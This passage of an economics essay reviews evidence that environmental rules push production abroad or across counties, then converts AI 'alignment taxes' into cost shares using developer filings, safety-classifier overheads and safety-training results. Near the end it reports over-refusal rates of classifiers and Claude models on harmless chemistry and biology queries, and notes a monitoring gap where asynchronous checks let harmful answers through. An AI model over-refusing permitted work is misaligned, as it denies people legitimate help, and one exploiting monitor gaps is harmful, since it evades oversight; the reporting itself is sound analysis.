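In 1995, Jaffe and colleagues found relatively little evidence that environmental rules had a large effect on competitiveness. They gave five reasons why the effects might be small or hard to detect, and only one of them is that compliance costs are a small share of production costs. That reason fits the relocation test, because in most industries differences in the cost of labor, energy and raw materials are much larger than the difference in environmental costs.

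Firms also had less reason to move to other rich democracies because those countries' rules were nearly as strict as America's, especially on air and water pollution. This was true however large the compliance costs were, since a firm saves on compliance by moving only if it costs less elsewhere.

Two more reasons concern how firms behave in countries with laxer rules. Multinational companies were reluctant to build plants there that didn't meet the latest standards, particularly after the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Local firms also seemed to install more pollution control than their governments required, sometimes much more. So what factories spend differs less between countries than the laws would suggest.

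These habits probably depend partly on cost. A company may give up a saving of 0.6 percent of sales to protect its reputation, but it would find a saving of 6 percent much harder to refuse.

The remaining reason is poor data, which can hide even a large effect. Besides the gaps in cost records, a country may have strict rules that it does not enforce. Random errors in measuring strictness also tend to pull its estimated effect toward zero. Only two of the studies in the review accounted for differences in what Jaffe and colleagues call the regulatory climate. If firms mainly want to escape delay and lawsuits, the other studies would have missed that motive.

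Levinson and Taylor observe in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect* that researchers who find no such effect often point to the small share of costs that goes to pollution abatement. A small share is a good reason to expect a small effect, but it does not explain an effect of zero. The manufacturing record is also a limited guide to other industries. If factories stayed put largely because rival countries had similar rules and multinationals built to one standard, a cost of 1 percent might still move firms in an industry where neither was true.

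### The dirtiest industries are often the hardest to move

Ederington and colleagues tested the small-share explanation directly. Using PACE data for 1978 to 1992, they estimated how an industry's net imports (imports minus exports, as a share of American shipments) changed when its abatement costs changed. If costs have to reach a certain size before firms react, an extra percentage point of cost should affect net imports more in industries whose costs are already high. They found no sign of this. Instead, the most polluting industries appeared to react least, though this estimate was statistically weak.

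They suggest that these industries react less because they are less mobile. They consider three obstacles to moving:

- Freight is expensive for some products. Cement makers have to stay near their customers whatever their environmental costs.
- Some plants need a large investment in structures. The owner of a board mill who moved would have to make that investment again.
- Firms in some industries benefit from being close together, where they can share trained workers and knowledge. Carpet mills are an example. A mill that left alone would lose these benefits, even if the whole industry would gain by moving together.

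When Ederington and colleagues allowed for all three obstacles, most of the difference between clean and dirty industries disappeared. Investment in structures mattered most and was the only obstacle whose effect remained statistically significant when they tested the three together.

When abatement costs rose by 1 percent of the cost of materials, net imports rose by 1.5 percent of shipments in highly mobile industries but by only 0.2 percent in highly immobile ones. (The paper's text describes these changes as decreases, but its coefficients imply increases.) In proportional terms, a 10 percent rise in abatement costs raised net imports by 3.2 percent in the mobile industries and 0.4 percent in the immobile ones.

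These estimates can be compared with the sales formula. Materials and energy come to 56 percent of the invented plant's shipments, so 1 percent of its materials cost is 0.56 percent of shipments. A cost of 1 percent of shipments would therefore reduce a mobile industry's sales by about 2.7 percent and an immobile industry's by about 0.4 percent. The figure for mobile industries is fairly close to the pump maker's 2.1 percent. It is well below the steel mill's 14 percent, as one would expect if firms with very price-sensitive customers absorb most of the cost.

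The size of the cost still matters in the study. The formula predicts the same loss of sales for each extra percentage point of cost, whatever the starting level, so an industry with costs of 2 percent should lose about four times as much as an equally mobile one with costs of 0.5 percent. But the study is evidence against judging which industries are likely to leave by cost share alone.

Two hypothetical plants, each shipping $100m of goods a year, show why. The first, a refinery, would save 1.8 percent of shipments by moving but lose $120m, so it would recover 15 percent of its moving cost. The second, a furniture factory, would save 0.34 percent and lose $15m, so it would recover 22 percent. Neither should move for these savings alone, but the furniture factory is closer to doing so, even though its compliance cost is less than a fifth of the refinery's.

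Heavy investment does much more to keep an existing plant where it is than to keep an industry there, because a firm building a new refinery has to spend the money wherever it builds. The firm will then be tied to that site for decades, so lax rules are attractive only if it trusts them to last. Freight costs and the benefits of clustering, by contrast, affect new plants as well as old ones.

### When a small share is enough

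Jaffe and colleagues mention a US government survey suggesting that some furniture makers had moved factories from California to Mexico because California had tightened its air-pollution standards for paints and solvents. Nationally, furniture makers spent only 0.34 percent of the value of their shipments on running pollution controls in 1991, less than the average manufacturer.

The national figure probably understates what these firms faced, since it averages them with furniture makers in states that had not tightened their rules. Their moving costs were probably low, because a furniture factory needs less specialized equipment than a refinery, and they could keep their American customers from a site just across the border. They could have escaped California's rules by moving to another state, so their choice of Mexico suggests they also wanted cheaper labor.

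A small compliance cost can cause a firm to move when other savings almost justify moving. Suppose lower wages abroad would save the invented plant $5.6m a year. Over 20 years that is worth $55m in present value, which is less than the $60m cost of moving, so the owner stays. If laxer rules would save another $0.6m a year, the combined saving is worth $60.9m, so the owner moves. The owner could truthfully say in a survey that regulation caused the move, even though lower wages account for nine-tenths of the saving. The number of firms that move because of a small compliance cost therefore depends on how many were already close to moving.

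Small cost shares are also a weak guide to whether firms will move when most of an industry's capacity has yet to be built, or when firms would leave little behind. They may rent their premises, for example, or be able to take their equipment with them. Firms are more likely to move if customers can easily switch suppliers and margins are thin, because a firm then can't raise its price or absorb the cost for long. The share may also be too low because it leaves out delays. If a one-year delay in getting a permit costs the owner of a $50m plant $3.5m, as in the earlier example, avoiding it is worth more than half as much as avoiding 20 years of the average plant's pollution-control costs.

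## Checking the prediction against where firms went

If the arithmetic above is right, stricter rules at home should have pushed little production abroad, and most of what did leave should have come from industries that are unusually polluting or easy to move. Economists have looked for this pattern in trade figures, plant openings and payrolls since the 1980s. Early studies mostly found no effect. Later studies found small effects on trade between countries and much larger effects on where firms build within a country.

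### Early tests found little

In the early 1990s, many Americans feared that a free-trade agreement with Mexico would lead factories to move there to escape environmental rules. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger (1993) tested this by checking whether American industries with higher abatement costs, as a share of value added, faced more competition from Mexico in 1987. According to Jaffe and colleagues, Grossman and Krueger measured this competition in three ways: total imports from Mexico, imports under special tariff rules for goods assembled abroad, and activity in the maquiladoras, mostly foreign-owned border factories that import parts duty-free and export most of what they make. On every measure, the amount of labor an industry used made a large difference, while abatement costs made a small and statistically insignificant one.

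James Tobey (1990) compared countries to test whether those with stricter environmental policies exported less from five polluting industries (mining, paper, chemicals, steel and other metals), after allowing for each country's natural resources, labor and capital. Strictness made no significant difference in any of the five. But Tobey had only a rough ranking of how strict each country was, and a country could rank high for laws it did not enforce. He also had only 23 countries, too few to detect a modest effect.

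Joseph Kalt (1988) did find an effect. He compared changes in the net exports of 78 American industries between 1967 and 1977 with changes in their compliance costs. The relationship was insignificant across all 78 industries, but among manufacturers alone, net exports fell significantly where costs rose. The effect was stronger when he left out the chemical industry. Chemical makers fit the theory poorly, because they had some of the highest compliance costs and still exported well.

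Between 1965 and 1988, North America's share of world trade in polluting goods fell from 21 to 14 percent and Southeast Asia's rose from 3.4 to 8.4 percent, according to a study that Jaffe and colleagues review. The shift could reflect local demand rather than flight from regulation, since developing countries were building more roads, factories and homes, and steel and cement producers tend to build near their customers. Rich countries still accounted for most exports of polluting goods in 1988.

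### Why comparing industries at one moment can mislead

Kalt looked at changes over time, while Grossman and Krueger, like Tobey, compared industries or countries at a single moment (a cross-section). A cross-section can hide a real effect because industries with high abatement costs differ from others in ways that also affect trade.

Levinson and Taylor show how this happens with American trade between 1977 and 1986. The 20 industries with the lowest abatement costs spent 0.12 percent of value added on running pollution controls, and the 20 with the highest spent 4.8 percent. Net US imports from Mexico were slightly higher in the clean group than in the dirty one, which on its own would suggest that regulation keeps imports out. The pattern with Canada was the reverse, probably because Mexico had cheap labor, which suits clean assembly work, and Canada had forests and ores, which suit dirty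 processing. We can't tell from either pattern what would happen if an industry's abatement costs rose.

Governments can create the same illusion by exempting industries that face foreign competition from costly rules. If a government exempts its steelmakers because it expects them to lose business to foreign rivals, the data will show an industry with low abatement costs and high imports. A researcher who compares it with a strictly regulated industry that faces no foreign competition will find that higher costs go with lower imports. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite evidence that American policy does respond to trade in this way.

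A rule can also change the averages by changing which industries remain. Suppose a sector has two industries, each with value added of $50m. The clean one spends 1 percent of its value added on abatement and the dirty one 5 percent, so the sector's average is 3 percent. A new rule doubles both costs, which would raise the average to 6 percent if both industries stayed. But if the dirty industry closes and imports replace its output, only the clean one remains, and it spends 2 percent. The sector's average abatement cost has then fallen from 3 percent to 2 percent while its imports have risen.

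Something like this probably happened in the United States. Levinson and Taylor calculate that manufacturers' abatement costs, as a share of value added, would have risen more between 1974 and 1994 if the mix of industries had stayed the same. They don't claim that regulation caused the whole change in the mix. They also note that the bias could run the other way, since some very dirty industries need to be near a mine or forest, while cleaner assembly plants can move easily.

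### Following the same industries over time

Levinson and Taylor dealt with these problems in two steps. They first followed about 130 industries from 1977 to 1986 and asked whether net imports grew fastest where abatement costs grew fastest. This comparison removes the effect of anything about an industry that stayed the same, such as its need for timber. The Mexican result changed sign, so net imports from both countries now rose with abatement costs.

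Exemptions and the closing of dirty plants can bias the estimates even when industries are followed over time. Levinson and Taylor therefore predicted each industry's abatement costs from income per person and pollution from other industries in the states where it had been located in 1977. Both affect how strictly a state regulates, but a surge in imports of, say, leather should hardly affect either. Using only the predicted part of each industry's costs, they estimated that a 1 percent rise in abatement costs raised net imports by 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada, measured against the total volume of imports or exports.

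The table shows what this implies for an average industry and for the 20 industries whose abatement costs rose most, in 1982 dollars.

| Industry and trading partner | Extra net imports a year from higher abatement costs | Growth in two-way trade, 1977–86 | The first as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average industry, Mexico | $14m | $154m | 9% |
| Average industry, Canada | $79m | $601m | 13% |
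| 20 hardest-hit, Mexico | $82m | $143m | 57% |
| 20 hardest-hit, Canada | $453m | $595m | 76% |

The hardest-hit industries each shipped an average of $21bn of goods a year. After nine years of sharply rising costs, the extra net imports from both countries attributed to regulation came to about 2.5 percent of those shipments. For the average industry, the figure was 0.6 percent. The effect looks larger when compared with growth in trade, since regulation seems to explain more than half of that growth for the hardest-hit industries. But net imports also rise when exports fall, so they aren't strictly a part of that growth.

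These effects are larger than the early studies suggested, and they fit the sales formula quite well. Abatement costs in the hardest-hit industries rose by 2.7 percent of value added, or about 1.2 percent of shipments at the invented plant's ratio. Each cost increase equal to 1 percent of shipments therefore went with a loss to Mexico and Canada of about 2 percent of shipments. The study of industry mobility by Ederington and colleagues implied a loss of 2.7 percent for highly mobile industries and 0.4 percent for immobile ones. They also found that environmental rules affected trade between rich and developing countries more than trade among rich countries, which makes up most of total trade.

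The exact figures in the table are uncertain. Every set of predictors that Levinson and Taylor tried failed the Sargan test, a standard check, which suggests that state conditions may be related to trade in some other way. The estimates also varied with the method used, from roughly half to twice the main figure for Mexico and from roughly three-quarters to more than twice the main figure for Canada. The figures for the hardest-hit industries rest on the further assumption that these industries respond to each dollar of cost as the average industry does, although many of them, such as oil refineries and steel mills, are hard to move.

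More cautious estimates come from following industries over time without predicting their costs. These are about two-fifths as large for Mexico and two-thirds as large for Canada, and they imply that the hardest-hit industries lost 1.6 percent of shipments instead of 2.5 percent.

### Investment abroad

Trade figures combine firms that lost customers with firms that moved. Investment figures measure relocation more directly, but their evidence is mixed. The clearest result comes from economist Rema Hanna's study of American multinationals with plants in nonattainment counties, where air-quality rules are stricter. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that the companies responded to those rules by increasing their assets abroad by 5.3 percent and their production abroad by 9 percent. Those are percentages of what the firms already had abroad, and they don't measure how much the firms cut at home.

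Other studies in the same review had mixed results. German chemical companies invested more in a country when it relaxed its rules by roughly the difference between Austria and Slovakia, a large step, but companies in other sectors did not. A study of British firms found that those with high environmental costs were no more likely than others to set up foreign subsidiaries. A study of American multinationals found that lax enforcement attracted them more than lax laws did, which supports the suspicion that rankings based on laws miss part of what firms care about.

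### Moves between counties are larger

Firms respond much more strongly to differences within a country. Vernon Henderson (1996) found that polluting industries shifted from nonattainment counties to cleaner ones. He and Randy Becker later estimated that nonattainment status reduced the number of new plants by 40 to 50 percent, which they revised to 26 to 45 percent between the 1997 version of their paper and the one published in 2000. The revised effect is still very large for a rule that costs most manufacturers less than 1 percent of sales. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that in New York State, nonattainment status reduced the number of relocating plants a county attracted by nearly 63 percent.

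Comparisons between states usually find much smaller effects. Studies of new plants in the 1980s found that differences in states' environmental rules did not systematically influence where firms built, though Jaffe and colleagues mention one study that found new branch plants in polluting industries were somewhat sensitive to those differences. Car makers choosing sites for assembly plants avoided only counties exceptionally far from meeting air-quality standards.

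Possible sites are more alike when they are closer together. Two neighboring counties offer nearly the same wages, taxes, customers and roads, so a difference in pollution rules can decide where a firm builds. The owner can also avoid the stricter rules by building just a few miles away. Sites in different countries differ in many other ways, so a difference in rules is less likely to decide the choice.

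Studies of jobs follow the same pattern. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), Michael Greenstone compared polluting plants in nonattainment and attainment counties from 1972 to 1987 and estimated that nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs because of the rules. According to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, that was 3.4 percent of American manufacturing jobs and less than 0.5 percent of all jobs. Matthew Kahn found that manufacturing employment grew more slowly in nonattainment counties between 1982 and 1988, especially in chemicals, metals and machinery. But plants there were less likely to close than plants elsewhere, perhaps because the strict rules for new plants protected them from local competitors.

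Some of the work moved to attainment counties, so the 590,000 jobs are not a national loss. Such moves also count twice in a comparison between counties. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 manufacturing jobs, and a rule in one of them causes 50 jobs to move to the other. The regulated county now has 950 jobs and the other has 1,050. A researcher who uses the second county as the baseline will conclude that the rule eliminated 100 jobs in the first, although only 50 moved and the country lost none.

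Greenstone's figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the national loss. It is probably also an upper limit on the effect of the same difference in rules between countries, since Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that relocating is easier within a country than across borders. But jobs that did move abroad would be a loss to the country they left.

Workers who lose their jobs lose earnings even when those jobs reappear elsewhere. Reed Walker found that the average worker in a newly regulated sector lost the equivalent of 20 percent of their pre-regulation annual earnings, mostly through unemployment. Together, these workers lost more than $5.4bn. Employers bore none of that loss, so a survey of compliance costs would miss it.

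Some industries lost hardly any jobs under strict rules. Oil refineries around Los Angeles faced some of the toughest air-quality rules in the country, yet Eli Berman and Linda Bui found no sign that the rules reduced employment. Their estimates for the 12-year period range from a loss of fewer than 3,500 jobs to a gain of 11,700. Jobs could increase because people have to run and maintain pollution controls. Refiners also had reasons to stay, since they sold fuel to one of the largest groups of drivers in the world and had a lot of equipment they could not move.

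### Carbon prices and free allowances

Europe's carbon market provides a newer test, because only plants above a certain size have to hand over allowances. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the market had caused carbon leakage in manufacturing, meaning a shift of emissions to countries with laxer climate policies. They used both the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them, for 2004, 2007 and 2011. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that a separate study of cement and steel from 2004 to 2012 found little sign that a higher carbon price increased net imports.

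The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarizes the broadest firm-level study, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans. They matched regulated firms with similar unregulated ones in the same country and industry, then compared how each group changed after the system began in 2005. Regulated plants cut emissions by 10 percent relative to unregulated plants between 2005 and 2012. Regulated firms' profits and employment did not change significantly through 2015, while their revenue rose by 7 to 18 percent and their fixed assets by 6 to 10 percent.

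The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on jobs runs from a loss of about 2 percent to a gain of about 7 percent, so a large loss is unlikely. The 10 percent cut in emissions is less certain, because it comes from 408 plants in four countries and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

A carbon price should not normally make firms' revenue rise. Some of the rise came from power and heating companies, which received free allowances that they could have sold, and raised electricity prices as though they had paid for them. The OECD also suggests that firms invested in cleaner and more productive equipment. But the regulated firms, which tend to be larger, may have grown faster even without the carbon price. If so, the matching did not remove every difference between the groups, and there could have been a small loss of jobs that the result doesn't show.

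The hypothetical European plant with shipments of €100m and emissions of 100,000 tonnes gives a rough idea of how much free allowances contributed to the lack of harm. Allowances cost around €10 a tonne for most of the period, so without free allowances the plant would have paid about €1m a year, or 1 percent of shipments. With 80,000 free allowances, it would have paid 0.2 percent. Free allowances therefore removed most of the cost, but even without them the low price would have kept it small for all but the heaviest emitters.

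Some firms received more allowances than they needed and could sell the surplus at a profit. The OECD reports that their plants did not reduce emissions significantly. It calculates that emissions would have fallen by about 25 percent instead of 10 if every plant had received half as many free allowances. Plants would also have paid more with fewer free allowances, so the generous allocation may explain both the mild economic effects and the modest fall in emissions.

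The Canadian province of British Columbia, by contrast, taxed carbon from 2008 without giving firms free allowances, and used the revenue to cut other taxes. Total employment rose by 2 percent relative to other provinces between 2007 and 2013, according to a study that Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe. But in basic chemicals, a tax of 10 Canadian dollars a tonne reduced employment by 30 percent, with a confidence interval from 15 to 48 percent. Employment in health care rose by 16 percent, perhaps because residents had more to spend. The loss in chemicals is large for such a low tax. It may partly reflect how easily firms could move work to the next province, and employment in a small industry can change a lot when one or two plants close.

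Economists can also use past differences in energy prices to estimate what happens when carbon becomes expensive. Joseph Aldy and William Pizer used American data from 1974 to 2005 to estimate that a carbon price of $15 a ton would raise net imports by 0.1 to 0.8 percent in energy-intensive industries such as steel, aluminum and cement. If the response grew in proportion to the price, €70 a tonne would raise net imports by roughly 0.5 to 4 percent. But that is a big extrapolation, because owners who ignore a small cost may reconsider their location when the cost approaches their whole profit margin.

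There is little direct evidence at higher carbon prices. In a 2025 study of French manufacturers, Jonathan Colmer and three colleagues found that regulated firms cut emissions by 14 to 16 percent without a detectable fall in output or a shift of production to unregulated firms. However, their data end in 2012, when allowances were still cheap. European makers of chemicals, steel and other energy-intensive goods cut production after 2021, as the carbon price rose above €50, but Russia was also cutting off Europe's gas at the time, and the two effects are hard to separate.

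Even at €70, most exposed manufacturers have not yet paid the full carbon price, because they still receive many of their allowances free. The EU's phase-out schedule cuts free allowances for steel, cement and similar goods by 2.5 percent in 2026 and by almost half by 2030. Until then, the European record mainly shows how industries respond to a carbon price when their governments shield them from most of it.

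### Safety inspections and wage campaigns

Evidence on labor rules is more scattered, but it includes a randomized trial. California's safety regulator chooses some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. The researchers found no detectable effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

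Because inspections were random, the result doesn't depend on finding a perfect comparison group. But both groups had to obey the same rules, so the trial measures the effect of enforcing them at individual workplaces, not whether the rules themselves drive firms away. Fixing a dangerous machine is mostly a one-off expense, which an owner could not recover by leaving the state. With 409 pairs, the study could also have missed a small loss of jobs.

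Clothing and shoe factories are a harder test because they need little fixed equipment, wages make up a large part of their costs, and their customers can order from another country next season. In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of tolerating low pay and poor conditions at their suppliers in Indonesia. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wages and jobs at the targeted factories with those at other Indonesian factories.

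Real wages rose substantially at the targeted factories. Profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant fall in total employment. The simple sales formula predicts that such mobile factories would lose many orders when their wages rise. One reason they didn't may be that the pressure to raise wages came through their customers. A brand that has been publicly shamed over low wages gains little by moving its orders to a cheaper factory where campaigners may find the same problem. A government that raised wages by law would not have given foreign buyers this reason to stay.

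New Jersey's restaurants were unlikely to leave the state when its minimum wage rose, and economists disagreed instead about whether they employed fewer people. David Card and Alan Krueger found that restaurant employment in New Jersey did not fall relative to Pennsylvania's after the increase. Other economists later used payroll records and reported a decline.

### Real effects in a few sectors

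Dechezleprêtre and Sato revisited Jaffe and colleagues' 1995 question in 2017, after two more decades of research. They concluded that strict environmental rules can have real adverse effects on trade, employment, plant location and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects are small compared with general trends in production. Transport costs, closeness to customers, the quality of local workers and the supply of raw materials matter more than environmental rules to where firms produce and invest.

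Greenstone estimated that air-quality rules eliminated at most 3.4 percent of manufacturing jobs over 15 years. Between 1998 and 2009, American manufacturers cut 35 percent of their jobs while their output rose by 21 percent. Even if air-quality rules had caused another loss as large as Greenstone's upper limit in those 11 years, that would be only about a tenth of the decline.

The harm is concentrated in a small group of basic industries. Dechezleprêtre and Sato say these industries use a lot of energy, cannot pass on the full cost to customers and have little capacity to develop new processes. A steelmaker in that position cannot judge its own prospects from the average across all manufacturing.

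They offer two explanations for why firms and politicians worry so much about an effect that researchers find to be small. Firms may exaggerate the threat to win weaker rules, or blame regulation for closures they would have made anyway. Governments may also have kept rules loose wherever firms were likely to leave. If so, the small effects partly reflect exemptions and free allowances, and stricter rules without them could drive out more production than the record suggests.

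## Putting alignment taxes in the same units

Manufacturers report pollution-control costs in dollars, which convert easily into a share of sales. AI researchers mostly report alignment taxes as points lost on a test, extra computing or weeks of delay. Each needs its own conversion, and some conversions depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, sorts alignment taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. A development tax is what the developer spends on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to release it.

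Performance taxes, development taxes and delays correspond fairly closely to Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness. He calls a system performance-competitive if it does its tasks as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. The match is not exact, because a developer can often restore lost performance by paying for more computing, which makes the system more expensive to run.

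### Converting lost performance into computing

Leike's measure of lost performance relies on this possibility. If an aligned model needs T percent more computing for inference (running a finished model) to match the unaligned one on a task, its alignment tax on that task is T percent.

One way to spend the extra computing is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the best. A model that needs best-of-2 on every task uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100 percent. Leike also considers a model that needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of its tasks, and calculates the tax as 4 × 10 percent, or 40 percent. The correct figure is 30 percent, because the unaligned model would also have written one answer to each of those tasks. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one answer each and 10 take four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100. In general:

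inference tax = share of tasks affected × (n − 1)

Leike's slip is the same as counting reports that firms already send as a cost of a new rule. His formula also leaves out the computing needed to pick the best answer, which can be substantial if another large model picks it.

### What share of costs goes to inference

An inference tax applies only to the cost of running models. To compare it with the cost of a pollution rule, we have to multiply it by that cost's share of the total:

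tax as a share of total cost = inference tax × inference's share of total cost

The best current figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October 2026 before the company offered shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29bn and spent $2.38bn on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its operating loss was $693m, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so its operating costs were about $17bn. The table shows what a 10 percent inference tax, the level Leike thought might be prohibitive, would have cost Anthropic in two successive years.

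| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Serving cost as share of revenue | 88% | 15% |
| Serving cost as share of operating costs | 31% | 14% |
| A 10% inference tax as share of revenue | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| A 10% inference tax as share of operating costs | 3.1% | 1.4% |

The same tax fell to a sixth of its former share of revenue in one year, because revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. A 10 percent inference tax would cost about $1.5m for a company with $100m in revenue and Anthropic's 2026 ratio of serving costs to revenue. The invented plant, with the same sales, spends $0.62m on running its pollution controls.

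These shares are slightly too low, because they leave out the cost of serving people who use Claude without paying. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640m in the first half of 2026. Including that amount would raise the cost of a 10 percent tax from 1.5 to 1.9 percent of revenue.

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 12 to 85 percent over the same year. That margin overstates how large an inference tax Anthropic could absorb, because the company has to spend much of the money on developing its next model. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If half of Anthropic's research and development spending counted as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin for the first half of the year would have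 been about 55 percent. The 50 percent share is arbitrary, as OnlyCFO says, but comparing Anthropic with a manufacturer whose designs sell for years requires some such adjustment.

The results for OpenAI could be quite different. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that the company spent $34bn in 2025 and had revenue of $13bn. I have no source for the share spent on inference, but if it was a third, a 10 percent inference tax would have been 3.3 percent of OpenAI's costs and 8.7 percent of its revenue. Any cost is a larger share of revenue than of total costs when a company spends more than it earns.

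The conversion also assumes that a developer can buy more computing at the price it already pays. According to Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, customers want more computing than the company has. If Anthropic could not get more, it could respond to a 10 percent tax by serving about 9 percent fewer requests (1 − 1/1.1), which would lose it up to 9 percent of its revenue. Or it could move $238m of computing from training, research and internal use, which would cut that budget by 4 percent and might slow its next model. Either choice could cost more than the 1.5 percent in the table.

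### The cost of screening requests

Safety classifiers are the easiest alignment tax to convert, because developers already measure how much computing they use. A classifier is a usually small model that screens users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what Claude may and may not discuss. *Exstill* (2026) reports results for two generations of these classifiers.

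Anthropic published the first version of its classifiers in January 2025. In its tests, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules) from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run Claude and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. By 2026, Anthropic estimated that a newer version added about 1 percent to computing, based on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the newer version refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

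At the 2026 ratio of serving costs to revenue, the first version would cost 3.5 percent of revenue and the newer one about 0.15 percent. The second figure is roughly a quarter of the share of sales that American manufacturers spent running pollution controls in 1991. The fall from 23.7 to 1 percent in little more than a year resembles what happened with environmental rules, which often cost less than forecast.

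These are Anthropic's own estimates, and other safeguards may cost more. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misalignment whenever the model uses outside tools, and describes the computing cost as significant. Some savings may also weaken the protection. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which conversations need a closer check, and sometimes runs that check separately so that users don't have to wait. A harmful answer could then reach the user before the check finishes.

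Wrongly refusing a request also reduces performance, and extra computing may not restore it. If every request brought in the same revenue, refusing 0.05 percent of them would cost at most 0.05 percent of revenue. But false refusals are concentrated among certain users, much as pollution costs are in certain industries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26 percent of those in a harder, graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but needed more computing.

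Biologists may have similar trouble with newer models. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on 844 records of biological sequences, some harmless and some from toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38 percent of the harmless records and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no records of either kind. If scientists in these fields provided 2 percent of a developer's revenue and half of them left because of refusals, the developer would lose 1 percent of its revenue, nearly seven times the computing cost of the newer classifiers.

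### What it cost to align InstructGPT

Other safety measures change the model itself, and their cost is harder to express in money. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. Leike reports that the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

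On average, however, people comparing answers to typical requests significantly preferred those of an aligned InstructGPT model with 1.3bn parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175bn. The computing needed to run a model rises roughly with its number of parameters, so OpenAI got answers people preferred using about 1 percent as much, which is a large negative tax in Leike's units.

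The result depends on the baseline. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it often failed to do what users asked. A competitor with no concern for safety would still train its model to follow instructions, because customers want that. The alignment tax that matters for competition is therefore the cost of whatever a developer adds beyond instruction training, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Leike notes that the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out the cost of such restrictions.

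Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that spending, on software, staff and raters, would have been about the same for a model ten times larger. If the larger model also cost ten times as much to develop, aligning it would have added only 0.5 to 2 percent to its cost. But Leike expects developers to do more alignment work on larger models because more money is at stake.

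No comparable figure seems to exist for current models. If alignment took 5 to 20 percent of Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, it would have cost 1.8 to 7.3 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, excluding salaries. That could easily exceed the cost of running classifiers. Unlike an inference tax, it would not rise with the number of requests, so a developer with few customers would spend a larger share of its revenue on it, as a small newcomer does on a license.

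### Reasoning lost to safety training

More recent research concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterward restored its safety but made it worse at reasoning. The paper compared two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also hurt its reasoning more.

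Newer methods reduce the loss considerably. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of safety training to models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. The table shows the models' average scores, out of 100, on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. STAR-1 and Alpha-Align are earlier methods.

| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | After Alpha-Align | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
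|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5bn | 45.9 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 47.4 |
| 7bn | 65.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| 14bn | 73.4 | 64.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 |

The two earlier methods lowered scores by between 2 and 9 points. SAVeR² lowered the 7bn model's score by less than a point and slightly raised the scores of the other two models, while making all three much safer. The 7bn model's average score on the safety tests rose from 44 to 93.

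SAVeR² limits the damage by correcting each small step of training. At every step, the method calculates one change to the model's parameters that would make it safer and another that would make it reason better. If the safety change would harm reasoning, the method subtracts the harmful part:

corrected change = safety change − (overlap ÷ length² of the reasoning change) × reasoning change

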